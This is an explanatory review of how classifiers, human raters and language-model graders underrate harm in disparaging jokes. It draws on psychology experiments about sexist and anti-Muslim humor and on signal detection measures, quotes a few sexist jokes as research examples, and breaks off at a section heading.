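# Harmful content told as a joke: how classifiers, human raters and language models rate it

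## Background: evaluators, and what it means to underrate a joke

Harm evaluation means labelling or scoring texts by whether they are harmful, for example hateful, threatening, or demeaning to a group of people. Developers of language models rely on it to choose training text and to check what their models write, and social media companies rely on it to decide which posts stay up. Humor makes the task harder because a joke can contain the same insult as a plain statement while its teller disowns it, and because some jokes repeat an insult only to ridicule the people who believe it. An evaluator can therefore err by passing a harmful joke or by condemning a harmless one. Nearly all the research concerns jokes about social groups, such as women, Muslims or gay men, so there is little reason to think its findings apply to jokes about, say, weapons or suicide.

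### Classifiers, human raters and model graders

A classifier is a model trained to give a text a label or a score for harm, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". Classifiers are fast and cheap to run, so they tend to be used where there is the most text to check, as in filtering training data, though simple keyword lists are used for that too. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Beam ran automated filters over the text they had gathered for training to remove "not safe for work" material and personal information. They left detection tailored to individual harms for later. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice afterwards, whether the filter misses a harmful joke, which becomes one more line for the model to learn from, or removes a harmless one.

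Human raters are people who label texts for a dataset, an experiment or a platform. For *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to sort tweets from US hate groups into explicit hate, implicit hate and no hate. Three workers labelled each tweet, after passing a short test on the definitions. At least two of the three agreed on 95.3% of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6%. Few of these tweets were jokes. Platforms' raters disagree too. In one case before the Oversight Board, a body that hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, Meta had removed one image from a post as hateful. A second reviewer upheld the removal, but Meta's policy experts, who could see the post's other images, then reversed it.

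A model grader is a language model prompted to score or label another text. In *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026), seven volunteers labelled about 3,000 written jokes, 6,000 images and 1,200 videos as harmful or safe, and the researchers then prompted GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and other models to make the same decision. A collection like this, with fixed labels that anyone can use to test a model, is called a benchmark. Model graders also do much of the sorting in red-teaming, where testers try to provoke a model into harmful output and may collect more answers than people could read.

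Classifiers usually learn from human raters' labels, and developers usually check model graders against such labels. If the raters underrated the harm in jokes, a classifier trained on their labels will probably underrate it too, and a test against the same labels won't reveal the error.

### Humor and its relatives

Peter McGraw, who directs a humor research laboratory at the University of Colorado, says in the CU Boulder Today interview *Why we laugh—or lash out—at political jokes* (2025) that people find something funny when it seems both wrong and OK to them at the same time. A mild example is the joke about a person who is afraid of elevators and is taking steps to avoid them. The pun misuses a phrase, but nobody minds. If McGraw is right, this is awkward for harm evaluation, because a rater who is amused by a joke has already judged it more or less OK, and that is close to the judgement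 the rater has to make.

Irony is saying the opposite of what one means and expecting the audience to notice, as when someone remarks on the lovely weather in a downpour. Sarcasm is traditionally irony that ridicules someone, such as saying "great parking" to a driver who has taken up two spaces. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (2023), a review of research on generating humor and irony, notes that many researchers treat irony and sarcasm as one thing, partly because people increasingly do so in everyday usage. A dataset of "sarcasm" may therefore include a lot of text that ridicules nobody.

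Satire ridicules in order to criticise. A gentle example would be a mock press release in which a ministry sets up a committee to reduce the number of committees. The Oversight Board's *Elon Musk Satire* (2024) concerns a harsher example, an Instagram post satirising Musk's engagement with extremists on his platform. Meta removed the post under its rule against dangerous organisations. The user objected that the post criticised Musk and did not endorse Hitler or the Ku Klux Klan. After the Board raised the case, Meta agreed that the removal was a mistake and restored the post.

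Disparagement humor amuses by belittling a person or a social group. In a 2016 article in The Conversation, the psychologist Thomas Ford limited the term to jokes about social groups and their representatives. Ferguson and Ford's definition, which Pound quotes in *Jokes are No Laughing Matter*, covers any target. The wider definition is more useful for evaluating harm, though most of the evidence concerns groups. *A Framework for Thinking about the (not-so-funny) Effects of Sexist Humor*, a 2010 review by the psychologists Woodzicka and Ford, opens with a joke the basketball commentator Charles Barkley told on air, that nobody needs to fix a woman's watch because there is a clock on the stove. Ford says such jokes deliver a hostile message together with a second message that the first does not count.

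These are all kinds of humorous framing, which means presenting content as a joke, irony, sarcasm or satire. The framing can come from the form of the text, such as a riddle with a punchline, or from a signal around it, such as laughter or a comedy stage.

Humorous content is easy to confuse with implicit content. Implicit hate expresses hostility to a group without slurs or open statements, whether or not it is funny. Harmful jokes are often implicit. Of the 1,537 written jokes that Sharshar and colleagues' raters judged harmful, 1,076 (70%) were implicit, meaning that a reader needs some inference or cultural knowledge to see the harm. But most implicit hate isn't humorous. ElSherief and colleagues sorted 4,153 implicitly hateful tweets into six classes and a remainder, and only 134 of them, about 3%, fell under irony, which covers sarcasm, humor and satire. Nearly nine in ten complained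 that white people were the real victims, promoted hateful movements, or spread stereotypes and misinformation. Neither percentage holds for the internet at large, since Sharshar and colleagues picked their jokes by hand and ElSherief and colleagues had filtered out openly offensive tweets.

This distinction helps identify why a classifier misses a harmful joke. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, notes that many datasets use keywords as a stand-in for hate, and that models that cannot detect implicit hate rely only on vocabulary. Such a classifier will not flag Barkley's joke because it contains no suspicious word. The humor does not cause the error, since the classifier would also miss an equally indirect remark that wasn't humorous.

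### Underrating, and why the content must match

An evaluator underrates a joke when it gives the joke a lower harm score than an equally harmful plain statement. If the evaluator only answers yes or no, underrating appears as a higher miss rate for harmful jokes than for equally harmful plain statements. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the evaluator marks as harmless, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it marks as harmful.

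A miss rate for jokes alone does not establish underrating. In *Harm or Humor*, GPT-5.2 missed about 11% of the harmful English text jokes, and its overall accuracy implies that it flagged about 8% of the safe ones. Every item in the collection is a joke, so the 11% can't be compared with a miss rate for harmful text that isn't joking. The model might have missed just as many of the same insults in plain prose.

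Comparing jokes with plain statements from a different source does not help much either. Jokes from a humor site and posts from an extremist forum differ in whom they attack, how viciously, and in what words, and any of these differences could account for a gap in scores. Testing the claim requires a matched comparison, in which the content stays the same and only the framing changes. Psychologists met this problem before computer scientists did. Woodzicka and Ford discuss a 1993 study in which people judged men and women more stereotypically after watching sexist comedy sketches than after watching neutral ones. The study had no condition with the same sexism and no humor, so it could not show that humor contributed anything. When Ford and others later ran an experiment that included comparable non-humorous disparagement, sexist jokes had no distinctive effect on men's stereotypes of women.

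It is hard to write a serious statement that differs from a joke only in humor. Barkley's joke and the sentence "women belong in the kitchen" also differ in explicitness, so either difference could explain a lower score for the joke. A researcher can keep the words the same and change only the context, for example by putting the same sentence in a comedy routine and in a speech. This keeps the content fixed, but it tests the signals of humor and leaves out the joke form. A researcher can instead rewrite the joke as a plain remark that is equally indirect, but then somebody has to judge whether the two make the same claim.

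### When a lower score is a mistake

The joke may do less harm than the statement, in which case the lower score is correct. Whether it is correct depends on what the evaluator is supposed to measure, and there are several possibilities.

One possible standard for rating a joke is the speaker's intent. Meta's current *Hateful Conduct* policy allows people to repeat slurs to condemn or report on them if their intention is clear, and Meta may remove the post if it is not. But an evaluator seldom has more than the text. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, collected tweets that their own writers had labelled as sarcastic or not, and the best sarcasm detectors of the day did worse on these than on earlier datasets. Good intentions also do not determine a joke's effect. In The Conversation, Ford recounts how the comedian Dave Chappelle played a pixie in blackface to show the absurdity of racism.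 During the taping, a white person on the set laughed in a way that Chappelle took for laughter at him.

Another possible standard is the joke's effect on its target. Woodzicka and Ford describe a 1998 experiment in which women reported more disgust and anger at sexist jokes than at non-sexist ones, and *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy* adds that women with a stronger gender identification reacted more negatively to sexist jokes. This is decent evidence that the jokes hurt. But the experiment compared jokes with other jokes, so it doesn't show whether the same remarks would have hurt more if made seriously.

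If the score measures the effect on the audience, a joke might deserve a higher score than an equivalent plain statement. Some experiments have found that sexist jokes make listeners who are hostile toward women more tolerant of sexism than such statements do. But audiences can interpret the same joke differently. Ford cites research from the 1970s on the television comedy *All in the Family*, whose central character is a bigot. Viewers low in prejudice saw the program as a satire on bigotry, while highly prejudiced viewers enjoyed it as mockery of the people he despised, so no single score could be right for both groups.

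A written policy at least makes the standard explicit. Meta now allows satire that would otherwise break its rules, provided that the post mocks the offending elements or attributes them to someone else in order to mock or criticise that person. Jokes that merely mock the victims of a hate crime are still forbidden. The rule used to be stricter. *Comment related to Armenian people and the Armenian Genocide* (2023), Meta's notice about a 2021 case, concerns a meme in which Turkey must choose between denying the genocide and justifying it. Meta removed the meme and explained that it did not allow hate speech even in satire. Removing the same satirical post could therefore be correct under the 2021 rule and a false alarm under the current one.

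For a model grader, the definition in the prompt serves as the policy, and these definitions vary. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) assembles a series of them for use with language models. Some specify that hate speech can be implicit and can work through irony, while shorter ones omit this. One of the longer versions also exempts attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions, however offensive. A grader given one of the shorter definitions may fail to flag an ironic insult while still following its instructions.

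Sharshar and colleagues use another standard. Their guideline counts a joke as harmful if it includes sexual, violent, racial, religious or similar themes that could cause discomfort. One of their examples of explicit harm is a joke about a student who takes Viagra before an exam because his professor told him to study hard. The joke doesn't clearly belittle anyone. An evaluator that rated it harmless would be counted as missing a harmful joke on their benchmark, but might well be right by any standard based on whom a joke targets.

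Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, would resolve some of this by separating hate from offence. They argue that offence is an individual's reaction and varies legitimately from person to person, while whether a text is sexist or racist depends on whether it invokes a stereotype that exists in the culture. Researchers should therefore ask raters about the stereotype rather than about their feelings. They also want raters with relevant experience, and cite a finding that white raters were much worse than Black raters at recognising anti-Black racism. The proposal would help with jokes, because a rater who laughed at Barkley's line can still report that it puts women in the kitchen. But a strict test for the presence of a stereotype would also catch Chappelle's sketch, which used one in order to attack it. It seems raters must also consider what the joke does with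 the stereotype.

### Two ways to miss the same share of jokes

An evaluator could miss more harmful jokes than harmful plain statements, as judged by a given standard, for two different reasons. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, provides a way to tell them apart. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas.

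The theory pictures an evaluator as assigning each text some inner value, here its apparent harmfulness, and answering "harmful" whenever the value exceeds a threshold. Harmful texts get higher values on average, but the two distributions overlap, so errors are bound to occur. The hit rate is the share of harmful texts above the threshold, or 100% minus the miss rate. Two measures follow from it and the false-alarm rate:

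d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The first measure, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, and it is 0 when the evaluator cannot tell harmful from harmless. The second, c, is the position of the threshold. It is 0 when the evaluator favors neither answer and positive when it leans towards "harmless".

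Two hypothetical evaluators, A and B, perform identically on plain texts but differently on jokes. Each catches 90% of the harmful plain texts and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, so on plain texts d′ is 1.282 − (−1.645), or 2.93, and c is −(1.282 − 1.645)/2, or 0.18.

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain texts, A and B alike | 90% | 10% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
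| Jokes, evaluator A | 70% | 30% | 25% | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| Jokes, evaluator B | 70% | 30% | 1% | 2.85 | 0.90 |

Both miss 30% of the harmful jokes, so a study that reported only misses would find them equally bad. Evaluator A shows a loss of discrimination. Its d′ is much lower for jokes than for plain texts, and it also labels many more harmless jokes as harmful. Evaluator B shows leniency. It separates harmful from harmless jokes almost as well as it separates plain texts, but it requires stronger evidence before calling a joke harmful. Their d′ values imply that, given one harmful and one harmless joke, A would correctly pick the harmful one about 80% of the time and B about 98%.

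Two evaluators can have the same overall accuracy but differ in d′ and c. A worked example from the University of Birmingham compares doctors with an automated recognition system, each correct in 80% of cases. The doctors have a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. The system discriminates better, with a d′ of 2.36, but its c of −0.87 shows a strong bias towards answering "yes", and the extra false alarms reduce its accuracy to the doctors' level.

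The formulas assume that both distributions are normal and have the same spread. If either assumption fails, d′ will shift even when only the threshold has moved. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal-spread assumption especially doubtful. It can be tested with graded scores but not with yes-or-no answers, which is a reason to prefer studies that publish graded scores.

The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in their threshold, and remedies for that would fail if the inspectors had lost their ability to see the faults. Lowering evaluator B's threshold for jokes until it again catches 90% of the harmful ones would make it flag about 6% of the harmless ones, which is nearly its old performance on plain texts. The same change would make evaluator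 A flag 53% of the harmless ones. Evaluator A needs something that helps it distinguish harmful jokes from harmless ones, such as training on harmful and harmless examples that resemble each other, or more of the context in which the joke appeared.

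## The same sexist remark as a joke and as a statement

Some of the closest work to a matched comparison comes from psychologists studying why people don't challenge sexist jokes. In *What Did He Mean by that?*, Mallett, Ford and Woodzicka (2016) suspected that humor disguises the bias in a remark, making a woman who hears it less sure that the speaker is sexist and so less likely to object.

### A remark in an instant message

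The researchers ran two experiments, with 195 women in the first and 134 in the second. Each woman received a sexist remark during an instant-messaging exchange and was randomly assigned to see it as a joke or as a serious statement. The researchers measured how sexist she thought the speaker was. They also recorded her actual reply and coded whether it confronted him.

In both experiments, the women thought the speaker was less sexist when he made the remark as a joke. The less sexist they thought he was, the less they confronted him.

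The evidence is better for the first of these steps than for the second. Because the researchers randomised the framing, a difference in perceived sexism between the two groups must come from the framing or from chance. They did not randomise the perceptions. A woman who dislikes conflict might both think well of the speaker and say nothing, and her silence would then have little to do with her opinion of him. The first step matters more for harm evaluation, because raters only have to judge the remark.

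With these experiments' sample sizes, and if half the women received the joke, the two groups' average ratings had to differ by about 0.3 standard deviations to reach statistical significance. A shift of that size would hardly matter for a blatant remark. As an illustration, if ratings follow a normal curve and 90% of raters would call the serious version sexist, the joke would lower that to 84%. Three raters voting by majority would then catch it 93% of the time, down from 97%. For a borderline remark that 60% of raters would call sexist, the same shift leaves 48%, and the three raters would catch it 47% of the time, down from 65%. These figures suggest that humor would reduce detection most where raters already disagree.

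The full path, from joke to lower perceived sexism to less confrontation, appeared only among women who endorsed hostile sexism (antagonism toward women) at least moderately. For the other women, the joke may not have made the speaker seem less sexist, in which case choosing raters low in hostile sexism would remove much of the problem. Or it may have done so without affecting how they replied, in which case such raters would underrate the joke's sexism like everyone else.

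In the second experiment, among women who endorsed hostile sexism, those who saw the speaker as less sexist were also more tolerant of sexist behavior toward an individual woman and of sexual harassment in general. Mallett and colleagues conclude that humor can make a sexist message more dangerous than a serious remark.

The joke's lower rating may be partly correct as a judgement of the speaker, because a man who says in earnest that women belong in the kitchen is more likely to believe it than a man who jokes about it. The rating is harder to defend as a judgement of harm if the joke leaves its audience more tolerant of harassment. The joke is linked to tolerance through the women's perceptions, though, so that link has the same weakness as the link to confrontation.

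Neither experiment can show whether joking lowered the ratings by making raters more lenient or by making them worse at telling sexist remarks from harmless ones. To find out, the researchers would also have needed to test harmless remarks as jokes and as statements.

### Ratings of the remark itself

Raters usually judge a text and may know nothing about its author. *It's just a (sexist) joke* (Woodzicka, Mallett and colleagues, 2015) came closer to this task. In the first experiment, people rated how offensive racist and sexist jokes were, and whether the jokes deserved confronting, compared with statements expressing the same prejudice. They rated sexist jokes as less offensive than sexist statements, so sexist jokes also get the lower rating when researchers ask about the remark instead of the speaker.

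Cercas Curry and colleagues distinguish between recognising a stereotype and being offended by it. These people may have recognised the sexism but taken less offence at it. This effect is therefore more likely in a dataset of offensiveness ratings than in one where raters identify which group a text demeans and how.

People found racist jokes more offensive than sexist jokes, and racist statements more offensive than sexist statements. They also thought the racist material more deserving of confrontation. The reduction that Woodzicka and colleagues report for joking concerns sexism and may not be the same for racism. If people consider racism more serious, they may be less willing to let humor excuse it. A developer who measured the effect on sexist jokes and then corrected all joke ratings by the same amount could overcorrect the ratings of jokes about other groups.

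In their second experiment, participants judged how appropriate it was to ignore a prejudiced joke, to say "that's not funny", or to label it as discrimination. They found "that's not funny" the most acceptable reply, which criticizes the humor without saying whether the joke is prejudiced. They thought it more appropriate to call a racist joke racism than to call a sexist joke sexism, and they liked people who confronted racism better than people who confronted sexism. A rater who has to label a joke "sexist" is giving the kind of response these participants found less appropriate, although the rater doesn't risk offending anyone present.

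Bill and Naus (1992), in *The Role of Humor in the Interpretation of Sexist Incidents*, studied how 30 male and 30 female Canadian college students interpreted sexist incidents. Students who found the incidents humorous also tended to see them as less sexist and more acceptable. This correlation could run in either direction. Amusement may make an incident seem less sexist, or students may feel freer to laugh when they see nothing sexist in it. Either way, two raters may label the same text differently, and knowing whether each found it funny would help predict their labels.

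Bill and Naus found no effect of gender on these interpretations. This is weak evidence that male and female raters are interchangeable, because a comparison of two groups of 30 people will often miss a difference smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations.

The kind of sexism may matter too. Benevolent sexism is the flattering or protective sort, such as the view that women are too delicate for certain jobs. *What Did He Mean By That?* (Rose, Girardi and colleagues, 2018), a conference poster that shares its main title with the 2016 paper, varied both the type of comment and the presence of humor. Humor had a different effect on hostile comments than on benevolent ones, both in how sexist women found them and in whether women intended to confront the man. The poster's abstract does not give the direction of the difference. Humor might do more to excuse a hostile comment, since a benevolent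 one may not strike people as sexist in the first place. The opposite is also possible, if a comment can be too hostile for anybody to accept as a joke.

### Why a joke might get a lower rating

Humor researchers often attribute these results to a noncritical mindset. People normally ask whether a statement is true or fair and whether the speaker means it. Comic cues, such as a punchline or laughter, signal that they can stop asking. If they take the remark as a joke and find it funny, they enjoy it without weighing what it claims. If they refuse to take it as a joke, they stay critical and judge it much as they would a serious remark. Prejudiced norm theory, which concerns how jokes raise tolerance of discrimination, starts from the same mindset.

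This account fits the correlation between amusement and leniency in Bill and Naus's study. It could also explain why attitudes mattered in the instant-messaging experiments, if women who share some hostility toward women more readily accept the remark as funny. In The Conversation, Ford mentions another attitude, "cavalier humor belief", the view that a joke is just a joke. A person could hold that view without any particular hostility toward women, so screening raters for sexism alone might not exclude those who hold it.

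In *The role of social context in the interpretation of sexist humor* (2013), Gray and Ford compared the same sexist jokes in two settings, a professional workplace and a comedy club. People thought the workplace was stricter about sexist jokes than society in general, and the club more approving. The thesis version of the research, *The role of context in the interpretation of sexist humor*, gives the hypothesis that office norms discourage people from adopting a humor mindset, so they find the jokes offensive. The experiment supported the researchers' hypotheses, and since only the setting changed, the jokes' wording cannot explain the result.

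However, a change in norms could produce this result without any change in how critically people thought. Someone might weigh a joke's content just as carefully in both places and reasonably conclude that telling it does more harm at work, where colleagues cannot easily walk out.

A rival explanation is message discounting, in which the audience takes in the content but decides it doesn't count. Communication researchers tested this on political comedy. In their first study, 212 undergraduates read one of four monologues by the comedian Bill Maher. Humor was associated with greater liking for Maher, closer reading and less arguing back, but also with more discounting. In the second, 204 undergraduates read a message about the profit motive in medical research, drawn from Chris Rock's comedy. The researchers varied how funny the message was and whether it was credited to Rock. Readers discounted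 the funny versions more than the serious ones, although they processed both about equally deeply. Recall was about 62% in the humorous conditions and about 39% in the serious ones, so inattention does not explain the discounting.

The researchers also had trouble writing a serious equivalent. In one monologue, Maher argues that gun policy should be based on the guns that existed when the founders of the United States were alive, which were muskets. The joke makes a point about the constitution, but a serious proposal to let everyone carry a musket sounds ridiculous, so a reader might reject it for reasons unrelated to humor. Any matched comparison that turns satire into plain prose will have the same problem. Sexist put-downs are easier to convert, so the evidence on them is likely to be cleaner than evidence on satire.

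The two explanations imply different rating instructions. If raters understood the insult but set it aside, asking them what the text says about the group should be enough. If they never weighed the insult, they may need a reason to take the text seriously before they answer any questions.

Discounting may also fade with time. The funny version of Rock's message was no more persuasive at first, but after a week it showed a "sleeper effect", meaning its influence on opinion had grown. The usual explanation is that people remember a message after they forget why they dismissed it. If that applied to sexist jokes, a rater could honestly report that a joke had no effect, even though it would have one a week later. But this is a guess, because an argument about medical research is very different from an insult.

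A little evidence on topics other than social groups suggests that humor makes things seem less serious. Marketing researchers compared humorous public service announcements with matched non-humorous ones, and people judged a social problem less important to solve after viewing the humorous version. Those announcements were meant to help, so the result is at best indirect evidence about harmful jokes.

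### From a chat partner to a paid rater

The women in the instant-messaging experiments received the remark themselves. Confronting someone can be awkward or risky, and a rater who judges a remark in private doesn't face those problems. The finding about confrontation therefore probably doesn't apply to paid rating. The finding about perceived sexism might, because it concerns what the women thought of the remark rather than what they were willing to write in reply.

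The women may have judged the remarks more strictly because they were the ones addressed. A woman who receives a sexist remark has more personal reason to notice it than a rater reading other people's posts, especially a rater from outside the targeted group. If so, humor could soften a bystander's judgement more than it softened the women's in these experiments.

A more serious limitation is that the women judged the speaker rather than the text. "He was only joking" is an excuse for a person, and it is less relevant to whether a sentence demeans women. Asking raters about the text should therefore weaken the effect of joking, but the lower offensiveness ratings for sexist jokes suggest that some of it would remain.

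Guidelines should also weaken this leniency toward jokes, at least if they tell raters to disregard humor. With a rubric, raters see the questions that a noncritical mindset leads them to skip. Paid rating is also work, and participants in Gray and Ford's experiment judged jokes more strictly when the jokes were told in an office. But that result concerns where the joke is told, so a rater who reads a comedian's routine at work may still judge it by the norms of a comedy club. Guidelines can even build in leniency on purpose, as Meta's exemption for satire does.

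The reliance on students probably matters less than the participants' attitudes. Crowdworkers' reactions to jokes also vary with their attitudes. For *What's in a Tweet?*, Greenwood and Gautam (2020) recruited 451 people through Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and showed them tweets containing sexist jokes about fat women, sexist statements about them, or neutral material. Men high in hostile sexism were more willing to like or share the jokes than either men low in it or women high in it. The experiment resembles paid rating because it used crowdworkers and short texts. However, its main outcome was how participants judged a story about workplace harassment, so it does not establish that crowdworkers would give the joking tweets a lower harm score.

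The experiment also differs from rating work in the number of remarks. Testing many women on one remark supports a conclusion about women in general but not about sexist remarks in general, because telling a different remark as a joke might reduce the offense more, or not at all. A rater labels hundreds of texts, and the miss rate depends on how humor affects all of them. Repetition could make a rater less amused and therefore less lenient, or it could make each insult seem more ordinary.

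## What disparaging jokes do to tolerance of discrimination

Giving a joke a lower harm score than an equivalent statement is a mistake only if the joke does at least as much harm. One possible harm is that people who have just heard jokes about a group become more tolerant of discrimination against it. Thomas Ford and his collaborators have tested this since 2000, mostly with sexist jokes.

### Prejudiced norm theory

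Ford and Ferguson (2004), in *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor*, explain the effect with four propositions:

1. People who hear a joke adopt a noncritical mindset, unless the situation or their own convictions make joking seem inappropriate.
2. Someone who adopts this mindset for a disparaging joke tacitly agrees that, in this setting, nobody needs to be critical of discrimination against the group.
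3. That person then uses the perceived norm as a guide and becomes more tolerant of discrimination.
4. People who are already prejudiced against the group are more likely to accept the joke, to perceive the norm and to follow it.

Ford and Ferguson argue that highly prejudiced people hold back mainly because they expect disapproval, so they watch for signs of what others will accept. People low in prejudice have their own reasons to object to discrimination, which a joke does not remove. The theory therefore does not imply that jokes make unprejudiced people prejudiced. In The Conversation, Ford compares social norms to a rubber band with acceptable behavior on the inside. Sexist jokes stretch the band, so sexist men can express views that would normally fall outside it.

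There is decent evidence that hearing disparaging jokes does not create prejudice. Olson, Maio and Hobden (1999) ran three experiments to test whether disparaging humor affects stereotypes and attitudes. Only one of their 83 analyses found a significant effect, fewer than the four or so expected by chance. Their jokes targeted men and lawyers, who are not disadvantaged groups, but Ford later found no effect on stereotypes of women, even among men high in hostile sexism. *Disparagement humor and prejudice* (Ford, Richardson and Petit, 2015), a review of this research, concludes that the jokes release existing prejudice. Telling the jokes may have a different effect from hearing them. People who recited jokes about lawyers afterwards reported a worse opinion of lawyers, though reciting serious insults might have done the same.

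### Jokes compared with serious statements

In the first experiment of *Effects of Sexist Humor on Tolerance of Sexist Events* (2000), Ford had men and women read sexist jokes, sexist statements or neutral jokes. They then read about a male supervisor who called a new female employee by a pet name and made clear that he expected little of her. Among participants high in hostile sexism, those who had read the sexist jokes were more tolerant of the supervisor than those who had read the sexist statements or the neutral jokes. Ford found no such effect among the other participants.

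Ford wrote the statements by turning each joke into plain prose. In one joke, a woman trapped in an elevator asks a man to make her feel like a woman before she dies, so he takes off his clothes and tells her to fold them. The serious version was that a woman belongs at home and should do her man's laundry. People in a pretest rated the jokes and the statements as equally sexist. If they were right, an evaluator who gave both versions the same score would still have missed that the joke had the worse effect.

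But the pretest raters may have been lenient toward the jokes, as Woodzicka and colleagues' participants were. If so, a joke was more sexist than a statement with the same rating, and that difference could account for some of the extra tolerance.

Ford's next experiment avoids this problem because everyone in the comparison read the same sexist jokes. He told some participants to concentrate on the underlying message and gave others no instructions. Among participants high in hostile sexism, the jokes increased tolerance only in the group given no instructions. This fits a 1967 experiment in which people at first found aggressive cartoons slightly funnier than neutral ones. Ten days later, when the researchers told them to focus on the content, they found the aggressive cartoons less funny.

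In another of Ford's experiments, sexist jokes increased tolerance of discrimination when women told them or when participants did not know the teller's sex, but not when men told them. Ford and Ferguson suggest that people suspect hostility when a man jokes about women, and so take the joke seriously.

These experiments measured tolerance but not the perceived norm that is supposed to produce it. In a 2001 experiment, men imagined that they had behaved like the supervisor. Those high in hostile sexism expected to feel less guilt and shame after sexist jokes than after sexist statements or neutral jokes, and they thought other participants would be more tolerant of the supervisor's remarks. Ford and Ferguson added data from a pilot study and, in an analysis they call preliminary, traced a statistical path from the jokes to a noncritical mindset, then to the perceived norm, then to reduced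 guilt. The link between mindset and norm fell just short of significance, and the reported degrees of freedom imply that the analysis covered fewer than 30 highly sexist men.

A later experiment provides better evidence about norms because the researchers prompted half of the men to think about social norms before reading any jokes. Among men high in hostile sexism, this prompt increased tolerance after sexist jokes and tended to reduce it after neutral ones. This is consistent with these men following whatever norm the setting suggested.

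Ford, Boxer, Armstrong and Edel (2008) measured decisions about money rather than opinions. According to their abstract, reprinted in Discover's *Insert sexist joke here*, hostile sexism predicted how much participants would donate to a women's organization after they read sexist jokes, but not after they read sexist statements or neutral jokes. In a second experiment, participants decided how much to cut from the budgets of a women's organization and four other student organizations. Hostile sexism predicted the cut to the women's organization after sexist comedy skits but not after neutral ones. Richardson (2015) adds in *The Effect of Sexist Humor on Women's Social Influence* that the perceived norm statistically accounted for this result. Nobody in the budget experiment saw the same sexism without humor, so only the donation experiment is evidence that the humor made a difference.

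*Sexist Humor and Willingness to Discrimination against Women* (Fitzgerald, 2006), a thesis that Ford supervised, describes a donation experiment with the same three kinds of text. Hostile sexism did not predict donations to a men's organization, so the jokes did not simply make sexist people less generous. The thesis may share data with the 2008 article, so it should not count as an independent replication.

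In *Sexist Humor and Beliefs that Justify Societal Sexism*, Ford, Woodzicka and colleagues (2013) asked 80 men to imagine themselves among newspaper staff exchanging sexist jokes, sexist statements or neutral jokes. The men then rated claims such as "In general, relations between men and women are fair". After the sexist jokes, men who were one standard deviation higher in hostile sexism agreed with these claims about 0.66 standard deviations more. After the sexist statements and the neutral jokes, the difference was close to zero, at −0.01 and 0.08.

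Those near-zero figures are surprising, because one would expect men who resent women to defend the status quo even without the jokes. Ford and colleagues think that these men hid their views until the jokes made it safe to express them. The figures could also be low by chance. With about 27 men per group, a study would find a correlation of 0.08 or lower about one time in eight even if the true correlation were 0.3.

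The statements, unlike the jokes, also came with a note that they reflected each speaker's actual beliefs. The experiment therefore varied the speakers' apparent sincerity along with the humor. Sexist men might have been more guarded after the statements because they had been told the speakers meant them, rather than because the statements were unfunny.

### Why the target group matters

Ford and his colleagues expected jokes to have this effect for some targets but not others. Many people already consider prejudice against terrorists or racists acceptable, so there is no restraint for a joke to weaken. Society increasingly condemns prejudice against women, Muslims and gay men, but many people still have mixed feelings, a situation Ford calls "shifting acceptability" in The Conversation.

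In one experiment, 101 non-Muslim Americans read jokes about Muslims, serious statements with the same message, or neutral jokes. They then imagined being a shop manager who kept a new employee away from customers because she wore a burqa. More prejudiced participants expected to feel less ashamed and self-critical, but this relationship was significant only among those who had read the anti-Muslim jokes. The researchers also asked how critical other people would be of the manager. The jokes did not significantly change the effect of prejudice on these answers, which is a problem for a theory that depends on perceived norms. However, among people who read the anti-Muslim jokes, those who thought others would be less critical expected to feel less bad.

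In the pilot for this experiment, 31 people rated the two anti-Muslim jokes alongside neutral jokes and gave them an average of 6.3 out of 9 for disparagement. A different group rated the same two jokes without the neutral ones and gave them 3.2, almost the same score that others gave the serious versions. The neutral jokes probably made the anti-Muslim ones look worse. If so, the score a rater gives a joke depends partly on what else is in the batch.

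In another experiment, 205 people played a prison warden who controlled prisoners' access to things such as showers, fresh food and visits. More prejudiced participants gave Muslim prisoners less access, and anti-Muslim jokes strengthened this relationship from −0.36 to −0.68. Jokes about terrorists strengthened it almost as much, to −0.62, apparently because participants associated terrorists with Muslims. An evaluator who considers only the group a joke is about would miss this effect on Muslims.

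Neither kind of joke affected how participants treated terrorists. That result is weak because participants' average prejudice against terrorists was 7.9 out of 9, which left little variation in prejudice from which to detect an effect.

The researchers therefore replaced terrorists with racists, toward whom people's feelings varied more. They asked 162 white heterosexual students to divide $21,600 of budget cuts among four student organizations, and told them the university would consider their advice. After anti-gay jokes, students more prejudiced against gay people recommended larger cuts to a gay and lesbian organization. The standardized slope between prejudice and cuts was 0.61, compared with 0.10 after neutral jokes. Jokes about racists had no significant effect on cuts to an organization for the advancement of white people, but the slope was 0.30, so a smaller effect remains possible.

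The prison and budget experiments did not compare jokes with serious statements. Mendiburo-Seguel and Ford (2019) made that comparison in Santiago, Chile, in *The effect of disparagement humor on the acceptability of prejudice*. People there considered prejudice against politicians completely acceptable, while attitudes to prejudice against gay men were changing. Participants found prejudice against gay men more acceptable after jokes about them than after serious disparaging comments or no disparagement. Jokes about politicians had no such effect. The jokes about gay men also made prejudice against other groups in a similar position more acceptable, much as jokes about terrorists had affected the treatment of Muslims.

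If the theory is right, the same joke can have different effects at different times. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who considered homosexuality morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 56% in 2011. When most people openly disapproved, there might have been little restraint on discrimination for an anti-gay joke to loosen, and there might have been more once open disapproval became less respectable. The earlier joke could still have hurt gay people who heard it, even if their treatment was already so bad that the joke made little difference to it.

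### Sexist jokes and self-reported rape proclivity

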